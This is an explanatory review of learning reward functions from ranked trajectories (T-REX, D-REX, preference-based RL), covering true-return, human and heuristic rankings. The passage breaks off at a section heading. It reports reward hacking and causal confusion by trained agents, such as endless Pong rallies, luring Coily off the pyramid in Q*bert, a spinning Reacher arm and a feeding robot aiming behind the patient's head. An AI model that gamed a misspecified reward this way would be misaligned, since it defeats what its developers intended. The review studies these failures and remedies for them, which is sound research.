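# Where trajectory rankings for reward learning come from: true returns, human judgments and heuristic orderings

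## How a ranking of trajectories becomes a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to score highly on a formula that an engineer normally writes. Reward learning from rankings replaces that formula with a neural network. A person or a rule ranks recorded attempts at the task from worst to best, an engineer fits the network so that its scores reproduce the ranking, and the program then trains on those scores. Researchers developed the technique largely on video games and simulated robots, and developers use a closely related one to train language models.

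The agent is the program, or the robot it controls. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward is a number that comes with each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, though many formulations first multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that the near future counts for more. A trajectory is the record of one attempt from start to end, and a segment is a short piece of it. Researchers who ask people for judgments usually show them segments of a second or two, because people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to elicit reliably, as noted in *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from such comparisons. If a task already has its own reward, such as a game score, the true return is the sum of that reward over a trajectory. The learned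 reward is the function that the network computes.

Many tasks have no usable reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns more reward while doing the task worse. Reward design can also be hard in simulation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners in a simulated domain called Hungry-Thirsty because earlier work had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards there. Recognising good behaviour is often much easier than specifying it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, without defining a backflip.

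The ranking can come from true returns, human judgments or a heuristic ordering, which is a rule about how or when the behaviour arose. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) ranks most of its recordings by true return. This has little practical use, because the reward is already known, but it lets an experimenter check what the network has recovered. Christiano's team used human judgments, showing contractors two clips side by side and asking which was better. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that uses a heuristic ordering. It trains a policy to copy a demonstrator, makes the policy take random actions more and more often, and ranks the noisier runs lower without anyone scoring or watching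 them.

### From comparisons to a loss

Whatever the source, the fitting step is nearly always the same. The network assigns a number to each step, and the sum over a trajectory is its predicted total. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into a probability that one trajectory beats the other:

P(B over A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_B − R_A)))

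The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. The training loss for a pair is the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is −ln P of the labelled order. An optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses.

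Take three trajectories A, B and C, ranked worst to best, and suppose the network currently predicts totals of 1, 2 and 4.

| Pair | Difference in totals | Probability of the labelled order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| C over B | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| C over A | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The losses add up to 0.489. If someone mislabels the first pair and puts A above B, that pair's probability drops to 0.269 and the summed loss rises to 1.489. Flipping a label always adds the gap between the two totals, which is 1 for this pair and 3 for C and A. A wrong label therefore raises the loss more when the gap is large, which is a problem because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano's team reduced this effect by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability above 0.05 and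 the loss on any one pair below about 3.

The loss depends only on the total predicted reward of each trajectory, so the labels don't identify which steps contributed to that total. The network has to learn this from many trajectories that differ in their steps.

### The T-REX procedure

Brown, Goo and their co-authors introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), the standard way to turn a fixed ranking into a policy.

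1. Rank the demonstrations. For the Atari video games the team used 12 full games from a partly trained agent, which give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ordered pairs. The method needs only what the demonstrator observed, and can do without the actions.
2. Cut random segments. The program draws two trajectories and takes a piece of equal length from each: 50 steps for the simulated robots, 50 to 100 observations for most of the games. Sixty-six pairs are few for a network that reads raw screens, and cutting turned them into 6,000.
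3. Label each pair of segments by their parents. The piece from the higher-ranked trajectory counts as the better piece. Nobody looks at the pieces themselves.
4. Fit an ensemble with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the robots the team trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation to put them on one scale, and averaged.
5. Train a policy on the result. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises the averaged output. The ranking plays no further part.

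For the games, the team blanked out the on-screen score and lives counter so that the network could not use them. For the robots, they added the simulator's usual penalty on joint forces to the learned reward, and checked that this penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

With trajectories ranked by true return, the trained policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. *TROFI* (2025) reuses the procedure's loss and its way of cutting trajectories into segments for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from stored data alone. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the procedure to business software agents.

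### Why inherited labels are noisy

Step 3 introduces errors even when the ranking of whole trajectories is perfect. Suppose trajectory B earns 0 in its first half and 2 in its second, while C earns 1 and then 3, so C is better overall, 4 to 2. A segment from the first half of C (worth 1) can be paired with a segment from the second half of B (worth 2), and the pair then inherits a label that wrongly marks C's segment as better. The other three pairings of halves are labeled correctly. Brown and colleagues describe the segment labels as noisy and "only weakly supervised", and accept the noise in order to have enough examples.

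Some of the noise averages out. If every run passes through the same opening, opening states appear in the preferred and the less preferred segments about equally often, and the network learns neither to reward nor to penalise them. But it still learns a bias towards whatever is more common in the better runs, whether or not it is valuable. This bias is a systematic error that recurs for the same kind of behaviour, and cutting more segments from the same trajectories does not remove it.

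For most of the games, the T-REX team added a rule that the segment from the better trajectory must start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. In the example above, the rule removes the bad pairing. It also pushes the network towards rewards that rise steadily during the game, which suits games where progress only accumulates. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) shows how the rule fails where progress can be lost, using a game of capture-the-flag between teams of small boats. If a team loses two games, one worse than the other, the rule allows the end of the less bad game, when the team is already behind, to be compared with the start of the worse one, when the score is still level. The end segment is labelled better because it inherits the ranking of its game. A network trained on such pairs cannot easily learn a reward that falls below its opening value, as it should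 when the team is losing.

In long tasks, two segments may also show different subtasks. If one shows a boat attacking and the other shows a boat guarding the flag, there is no sensible way to say which is better. Crowley and colleagues therefore compare whole runs, keeping one state in every 40. Their learned reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, whereas a reward fitted to segments, as in D-REX, did not clearly respond to either. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from comparing whole runs, because their method also discards pairs whose label contradicts the game score and adds a term that ties the reward at the end of a game to whether the team won. They tested removing those other parts but did not test going back to segments. T-REX had already needed thinned whole trajectories for one game, the racing game Enduro, where short segments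 produced an agent that scored nothing.

### Ranking once, or asking throughout

T-REX uses a ranking fixed before the agent starts to learn. In an earlier method by Christiano and colleagues, the agent trains on the current learned reward while people compare segments of its recent behaviour and the reward network refits to all the comparisons so far. The judges therefore see new behaviour as the policy changes.

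They also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, without the loop. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The team's explanation is that the agent's behaviour moves away from the network's training data, so the network captures only part of the true reward and the agent maximises that part. T-REX had a similar problem in Pong two years later, when its learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

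Later work states the problem more formally. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model fitted once to answers from a language model's starting policy. As the policy changes, so does the reward model that best fits its current answers, and even unlimited data from the starting policy will not produce the new one. The argument assumes that the model cannot match human preferences exactly everywhere, which is a safe assumption for any real network. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) directly criticises T-REX and D-REX on similar grounds, because both optimise a frozen reward in states that the demonstrations may never have reached.

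The argument for ranking trajectories only once is that it takes less human effort. T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons per game and no supervision while the agent trained. An earlier system, discussed in an appendix to the T-REX paper, combined demonstrations with queries during training and used 3,400 labels. The two figures are not directly comparable, because judging whole games means watching far more footage than judging short clips. Still, someone who has a stock of old recordings and won't have access to judges later has little choice but to rank once.

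### What a ranking leaves undetermined

A ranking doesn't fully determine the reward function, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to every trajectory's total reward leaves the differences between totals unchanged, and therefore the preference probabilities too, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescale their learned reward to a mean of zero before training on it. The relative size of the gaps matters more because it can change which action is best. For example, trajectories A, B and C are ranked in the same order whether their totals are 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 4. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always leads to B or a gamble that leads to A or C with equal chance. The gamble is worth 2.5 on average in both cases, so the agent should gamble if B is worth 2 and take the safe action if B is worth 3. Even a perfect ranking of the three trajectories is therefore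 not enough to determine which action is better.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly what different kinds of comparison can reveal given unlimited data. Comparisons without error reveal only order, which the paper notes is not enough to find the best policy in environments where chance plays a part. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise, meaning errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, reveal more, because how often judges err depends on the size of the gap. In the worked example, if judges who compare A and B many times prefer B in 73.1% of cases, the gap between them must be 1; if they prefer it in 88.1% of cases, the gap is 2. Judges who never err give the same answer whatever the gap, so their labels don't even fix the scale. Doubling the totals to 2, 4 and 8 lowers the loss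 from 0.489 to 0.148, and only the limits that the engineer places on the network stop the numbers from growing.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times, so it does not show that sloppy judges are better than careful ones. When people err for other reasons, such as boredom or a misleading camera angle, their disagreement wrongly implies a small gap under the model. A ranking that gives each pair one label, as a heuristic ordering does, contains no information about the size of the gap between whole trajectories.

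A ranking may not contain enough information to identify the best model even when the judges agree on every comparison. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this for language models with an example in which two people agree on the better answer to every question but care about different questions, so they prefer different models overall. Because their comparisons are identical, no algorithm that uses only those comparisons can pick the right model for both.

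Correct labels can also mislead if the wrong pairs are compared. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a case with three actions, of which only action 1 has any true value. One demonstrator always takes action 1. Two others take action 2 almost always (95% of the time is enough) and action 1 otherwise. A fourth always takes action 3 and is the worst. Three comparisons correctly rank each of the others above the fourth, but the reward that best fits them under the T-REX loss gives everything to action 2 and nothing to action 1. This is because two comparisons favor action 2 and only one favors action 1, and the first demonstrator is never compared with the two who prefer action 2. The example requires rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1, so raising the reward for one action lowers it for others. A real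 T-REX network has no such constraint and could raise both, but it would still have no evidence about which should be higher.

### Why poor demonstrations can be enough

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older way to learn a reward from demonstrations, searches for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best possible, so an agent that optimises this reward performs about as well as the demonstrator. T-REX searches for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. If three robots run at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and the faster ones rank higher, a reward that increases with speed fits the ranking. That reward is higher still at 4 metres per second, a speed no demonstrator reached. This extrapolation is a guess, because if the faster robots also leaned further forward, a reward for leaning would fit the ranking just as well.

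The D-REX paper gives a condition under which the agent is certain to beat the average demonstration. Write the true reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, plus an error no larger than ε in any state. The agent does better than the demonstrator if

(return of the best possible policy) − (average return of the demonstrations) > d + 2ε / (1 − γ)

where d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour departs from that of the best policy. So there must be room for improvement, and the learned reward must be accurate. With γ at 0.99 the multiplier on ε is 200, and an error of only 0.01 per state uses up 2 units of return. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, and agents often succeed without meeting it.

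Rankings help with the accuracy. An expert who picks the best of three actions reveals nothing about the other two, one of which may be disastrous, whereas a ranking of all three separates them. A ranking also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any demonstration at all counts as optimal. Brown and colleagues put a number on the effect. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each correctly ranked pair says that the weights lie on one side of a plane through the origin (a half-space constraint), and a random plane of this kind cuts away half of the candidate weights. If every further constraint halves what is left, then k of them leave a fraction 1/2^k, and to reduce the ambiguity by x% it suffices to have

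k = log2(1 / (1 − x/100))

random constraints. That is 1 for a reduction of 50%, about 7 for 99% and about 10 for 99.9%.

These figures are optimistic. The repeated halving assumes that each new constraint is equally likely to rule out any wrong candidate, but candidates close to the true reward disagree with it on few pairs, so they take more constraints to rule out. With only two features, k random constraints leave on average a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the candidate directions, so a 99% reduction takes 99 comparisons instead of 7. Real comparisons are also not random. The D-REX paper describes sampling such constraints as infeasible in practice, and D-REX adds noise to a copied policy partly to get a wide variety of trajectories. Most pairs in a ranked list are also redundant. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but under a reward of this form the 11 comparisons between neighbours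 imply all the rest.

The derivation also assumes that every label is correct. A wrong label applied as a strict constraint eliminates the half of the candidates that contains the true reward, and no later comparison can restore it. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a wrong label raises the loss of the true reward but does not exclude it, and enough correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh that increase.

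## Ranking by the true return

Researchers judge every other ranking source by how closely it agrees with the true return, so a ranking of whole trajectories by true return has no wrong labels. Experiments with such rankings show which problems in reward learning remain when the labels are all correct.

Simulators and games supply true returns automatically. A physics simulator records how far a robot has run, and a video game keeps score. Logs of past attempts also supply them if they include the outcome. For example, Brown and colleagues ranked games played by novices using the scores stored in the Atari Grand Challenge, a collection of recorded human play. For language models, problems with checkable answers serve a similar purpose.

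### Why learn a reward that already exists?

In a simulator or game that already has a sensible reward, researchers learn another one mainly to test a method. They hide the built-in reward from the agent, but use it to label pairs of trajectories and, at the end, to grade the trained policy. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists four possible causes of a bad result: the network may fit its labels badly, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the human judges may make mistakes, or they may want something other than a high game score. Taking the labels from the score rules out the last two.

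In a more practical case, the logs hold only a final score for each attempt. These scores don't give an agent in training the reward it needs at every step, including in states that no log contains. Brown and colleagues point out that someone with the scores still has to infer why some attempts went better than others.

A network could also learn to predict the scores directly instead of learning from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tried this on segments of simulated robot behaviour and found that comparisons worked much better. They think this is because the robots' rewards vary widely in scale, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict. In Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

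The true return can also be too sparse to learn from. An agent that earns a point only on reaching the end of a maze gets no guidance along the way. In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) rank the agent's own trajectories by their sparse return, fit a reward to the ranking, train the policy on that reward, and repeat. The fitted reward typically gives a signal at most steps. They show that, under certain conditions, replacing the sparse reward with the fitted one leaves the best policy unchanged. Their agents needed significantly less experience than agents trained on the sparse reward, and sometimes no more than agents trained on a hand-designed dense reward. The method needs trajectories with different returns, and in the maze every trajectory scores zero until the agent first reaches the end.

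### Weak demonstrations in the right order

With 12 demonstrations (66 pairs) for each Atari game, ranked by score, T-REX achieved the following results.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 |
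| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 |

Hero was the only failure, but the last column gives the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games, so someone who trains once may well do worse. The demonstrations were also weak. T-REX succeeded in Seaquest with 747 points, but Ibarz and colleagues report a comparison in which an agent with access to the true score and an expert's games to imitate reached 12,400.

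In Hero, the player must go through a maze, blowing up walls and rescuing people, and the T-REX agent scored no points. The results with games played by human novices were similar. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360), which both require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

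For the simulated robots, the team varied the quality of the demonstrations by keeping only the worst trajectories from an agent's training, then including more of the better ones at each stage. Results are distances travelled, averaged over five training runs. With T-REX, the two-legged HalfCheetah covered 143 units, compared with 90 in its best demonstration. The one-legged Hopper covered 15.8, compared with 8.0 in its best demonstration, and almost exactly matched an agent trained with the true reward. The four-legged Ant covered 4.9 at stage 1, compared with 1.6 in its best demonstration. At stage 2, the best demonstration improved to 54.6, but T-REX reached only 7.3, less than a seventh of that distance, even though the demonstrations were correctly ranked. An agent trained with the true reward could reach 182. When Brown and colleagues plotted predicted returns against true ones, the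 correlation was weaker for Ant than for the other two robots.

### Asking an oracle during training

Christiano and colleagues tested their method with a scripted teacher, a program that replaces the person and answers each query using the true return. A scripted teacher that makes no errors is called an oracle. Other researchers deliberately add errors to see how many the learned reward can tolerate.

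On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 oracle labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and 1,400 slightly beat it, although training was less stable. The team suggests that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward, before that reward arrived. Memarian and colleagues later tried to get the same benefit from sparse returns.

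Atari games were harder. With 3,300 labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually came close, and in Breakout and Space Invaders they never caught up. Ibarz and colleagues combined 6,800 oracle labels with expert demonstrations and automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips. Their agent scored lower than a similar agent trained on the true reward in seven of nine games, including Breakout (85 against 310) and Hero (35,000 against 106,000). It scored higher in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500). They caution that the comparison is unequal because their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

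### Order without size

Some of the shortfall arises because error-free labels do not show how large the gap between two clips is. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. Ibarz and colleagues note that the network can learn the difference only if its training pairs happen to include clips with rewards in between. For example, if a clip with five 11-point events loses to a clip with a single 100-point event, the label shows that the larger reward is worth more than 55 points.

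They partly blame this loss of magnitude for the results in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and earns far more by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The labels did not show how much more, and the agent scored about 500. Lost magnitudes explain only some of the gap to 12,400, because the researchers had also hidden the end of each game from the agent. An end-of-game signal gives away information about the task, so they had put a small penalty in its place. The agent could more than make up for the penalty by staying underwater and shooting for longer, so it never learned to surface.

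### Ties and near-ties

If a game awards points rarely, two clips of a second or two will often both score zero. The oracle then rates them equal, and the training label assigns 0.5 to each. The loss on such a pair is lowest, at ln 2 (about 0.693), when the network predicts equal total rewards. The label therefore pushes the network to value the clips equally, even if one shows the player walking towards a key and the other shows the player standing still.

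Christiano and colleagues found ties tolerable because they never made up a large majority of the data and still carry information as long as they are not too common. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties, and their agents made no progress from comparisons alone. The agents began to make progress when expert demonstrations were added, since they then reached states where the clips differed in score. Ranking whole games, as T-REX does, largely avoids ties, and for the human games Brown and colleagues dropped recordings with duplicate scores. But when whole games are ranked, segments inherit their labels from their games, with the errors described earlier.

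In Enduro, points accrue continuously with the car's speed, so the oracle labels one clip as better even when the two differ by a single point. The reward network of Ibarz and colleagues could not reproduce many of these labels, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest achievable value. The agent still played well because the network had learned to recognize the events that matter most, such as crashes.

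Close pairs cannot always be ignored. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. At every step, a planner tries 256 action sequences in the simulator and acts on those that the learned reward rates highest. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips and could not tell the two clips apart in 55 of the pairs. With a reward fitted to those judgments, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs when the planner searched hard.

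They then replaced the person's answers with the true order for all 300 pairs, and the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had been able to decide, still in true order, it never opened. When they removed 55 random pairs instead, it still opened in 6 of 10 runs, so the smaller number of pairs was not the cause. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that the planner needed information from the close pairs, which a ranking by true return can include even when a person cannot order them.

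### A high score for the wrong reason

A ranking by score inherits any flaws in the score. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its steps while a snake called Coily gives chase. T-REX scored about 40 times as much as its best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the agent did this by repeatedly luring Coily into jumping off the edge for points, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward also predicted the returns of better games poorly. The largest success in the table is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward captured the aim of the game.

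A ranking by score would also be a problem for anyone who wanted an agent that clears levels, because it would put games full of this trick at the top. Montezuma's Revenge does not deduct points when the player dies, but the people who judged clips for Ibarz and colleagues marked deaths down. A ranking by score treats a reckless game and a careful one as equal if they end on the same number. This does no harm in an experiment, since the score is the target by definition. A company that ranks its logs by recorded sales or completed tickets has to check whether it wants more of what it is counting.

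### Behaviour the labels never covered

An oracle labelled the early clips that led to the endless rallies in Pong, so wrong answers cannot explain that failure.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from their most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward network kept updating during training, even though the frozen network had already been trained on a full run's worth of labels, which should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

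The team attributes this to the timing of the predicted reward. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, the predicted totals generally followed the true ones well, but over 25 steps they matched less closely. If the network gives its reward slightly too early, for instance, an agent could keep returning to the moment before a point without ever scoring it. While labels are still coming in, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, the judge marks it down, and training on the new labels corrects the network. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score with continuous labelling, but they saw persistent reward hacking only when the network was frozen. T-REX freezes its reward by design, and it too scored nothing in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. However, its demonstrations in those games were far weaker, so the two failures may have different causes.

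### Accurate predictions, bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of rewards that predict preferences well but still produce bad behaviour. It uses three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

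For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and made it act at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time, so that the trajectories would vary widely in quality. They recorded 324 trajectories and labelled all 52,326 pairs by true return. They trained a small neural network on these pairs to learn a reward, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and compared it with a policy trained for the same number of steps on the true reward. The results are averages over three runs.

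| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward given to its own policy | Learned reward given to the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The test accuracy shows that the network fitted the labels well, including on new pairs. The last two columns show that the agent optimised the learned reward well, because it collected more of it than the good policy did. Neither of the two remaining causes listed by Ibarz and colleagues explains the failure. The learned reward was accurate for trajectories like the labelled ones but wrong for those that maximise it.

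The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the labelled data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and the network learned this correlation. Suppose the fitted reward per step is minus the distance to the target plus 0.01 times the arm's speed. If speeds in the data stay below 10, the speed term stays below 0.1 and reorders few pairs, so it barely lowers test accuracy. But an agent that spins at a speed of 500 collects 5 per step from that term alone, so it can earn a high reward without reaching for the target.

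In Feeding, nearly all recorded approaches came from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, but the true reward depends on the distance between them. The two agree until the spoon reaches the mouth. Past that point the signed difference keeps falling, so the learned reward favours moving the spoon behind the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors reward confusion, meaning causal confusion that arises during reward learning. It relates them to CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

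More data did not reliably help. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, success rose only from 4% to 10%, while the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward rated the good policy at least about as high as the policy trained on that reward, and Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the reinforcement learning. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. This helps explain why T-REX did so well on the same robot, and suggests that success on running tasks is weak evidence of how well reward learning will do on tasks where the reward combines several features.

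Reacher's true reward does not depend on joint angles or the arm's angular velocity, and removing such irrelevant inputs from the network drastically improved performance. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Leaving out a relevant input was worse. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward had reached 97% success, removing the food from the reward network's inputs cut success to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The network needs that information to fit the labels, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it. In Itch Scratching, nothing worked until the researchers added an input directly indicating whether the robot had just made a scratching motion, although the network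 could in principle have computed this from its other inputs.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the labelled data but less closely on the states the trained policy visited. Even with only about 3% of labels wrong, the policies were much worse, although test accuracy stayed high.

### Remedies for reward confusion

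Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to penalise the agent for moving away from the labelled data, using a second network trained to tell labelled behaviour from new behaviour. Performance got even worse, because the agent could exploit the errors of both networks. They also tried labelling new data throughout training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded 10 trajectories from the current policy, labelled them by true return against each other and the old data, and retrained. The policies still performed poorly. This conflicts with the finding by Ibarz and colleagues that continuous labelling prevented lasting reward hacking in Atari. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, and Tien and colleagues describe theirs as preliminary.

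Another approach is to attach a reason to each label. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube was always red, so correct labels could not show whether size or colour mattered. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward ordered 98% of pairs correctly on similar data, but only 54% when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, which is so far below 50% that the network must have been mostly following colour.

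ReCouPLe adds a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each preference label. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories, and the training loss requires the preference to come from differences along that direction. When trained on two tasks whose colours were reversed, ReCouPLe reached 82% accuracy after the swap, against 60% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same tasks. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, its accuracy was still 78%. A program wrote the reasons, so they were always true. A log of final scores contains no reasons, so someone would have to add them.

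Bakshi and Bose found that choosing different trajectories to label helped most. With 500 labels on stored data, hard search against the learned reward lowered the drawer task's true return to 504, compared with 898 for the copied policy that the planner started from and 1,090 for a planner with the true reward. Some of this failure may come from wrong labels, since their scripted teacher agreed with the true order on 86–88% of pairs. When they instead used half of the 500 labels on trajectories that the planner had produced, the return rose to 834.

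The usual accuracy check, on held-out pairs, can miss a learned reward that ranks the planner's options badly. The reward fitted to 500 stored pairs ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 among the action sequences the planner was choosing between. For Hopper the mismatch was reversed, with a correlation of 0.08 per step on the labelled data and 0.66 among the planner's candidates. Someone who has the true return can measure the correlation among candidates with little effort by scoring a sample of them before letting the agent act on the learned reward.

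## Collecting comparisons from people

When a task has no score, someone has to watch the agent and judge it, usually by comparing two recordings. The engineer chooses how long the recordings last, what to tell the judges, which answers to allow, how many people judge each pair, which pairs to show, and when in training to show them.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. They chose the shortest clips for which the time people took to answer grew roughly in line with clip length. With very short clips, judges needed a while just to understand the situation. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame watched. In tests on the robots, getting the same results with single frames would have taken far more comparisons.

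Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano's team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those researchers, with less than ten times as much human time. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a labelling platform with public datasets of human feedback, used two-second clips for Atari and four-second clips for walking robots.

Viewers also cannot see some parts of a reward in a video. For example, the standard robot tasks penalise large joint forces, so Christiano's team removed that penalty. An engineer who wants gentle movements has to add the penalty to the learned reward separately, as the T-REX team did.

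### Instructions and answer options

The contractors in Christiano et al.'s study read a short description of each task and a guide to good and bad behaviour. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happened, judging only by what the clip showed. For Atari games, this meant ignoring any extra lives or higher level the agent already had when the clip began. They also had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips of it, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

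The guides also included rules for conflicting goals. For Hopper, distance to the right came first, and height mattered only when distances were nearly equal. For Ant, standing upright came before speed. Such rules make judges more consistent with one another, but they also return some of the reward design to the engineer.

The contractors could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The team handled ties the same way as the oracle's and left "can't tell" answers out of the training data. In the pendulum task, for example, two fallen pendulums were a tie, but a pendulum off the edge of the screen usually called for "can't tell". Yuan and colleagues offered only left, right and equal, and told workers to choose equal if they could not decide. This trains the network to rate two clips as equally good even when the worker was only confused. Leaving out undecided pairs also has a drawback,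 as Bakshi and Bose found when the drawer in their simulation stayed shut.

### Training and checking the judges

Yuan's team hired about 100 workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers saw a task description and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The team mixed in some pairs that experts had already judged and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold.

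They tested these measures on a simulated car turning left at a junction, using 300 expert-labelled clips as the reference. Adding the worked examples improved the workers' agreement with the experts, and adding the filter raised it further, to 98%. Workers can therefore learn to apply the researchers' criteria, but the criteria themselves could still be wrong. The driving instructions were also unusually explicit. They ranked reaching the destination and avoiding collisions above speed, and specified how close two speeds had to be to count as equal.

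### Several labels for one pair

An engineer can also ask several people about each pair and take a vote. If each judge independently picks the better recording 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. With six judges, 19% of pairs end in a 3–3 tie. If the engineer drops those pairs, the majority is right on 91% of the rest.

The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. Voting reduces random error, but if most judges misread a behaviour in the same way, the vote will be wrong however many people take part.

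### Which pairs to show, and when

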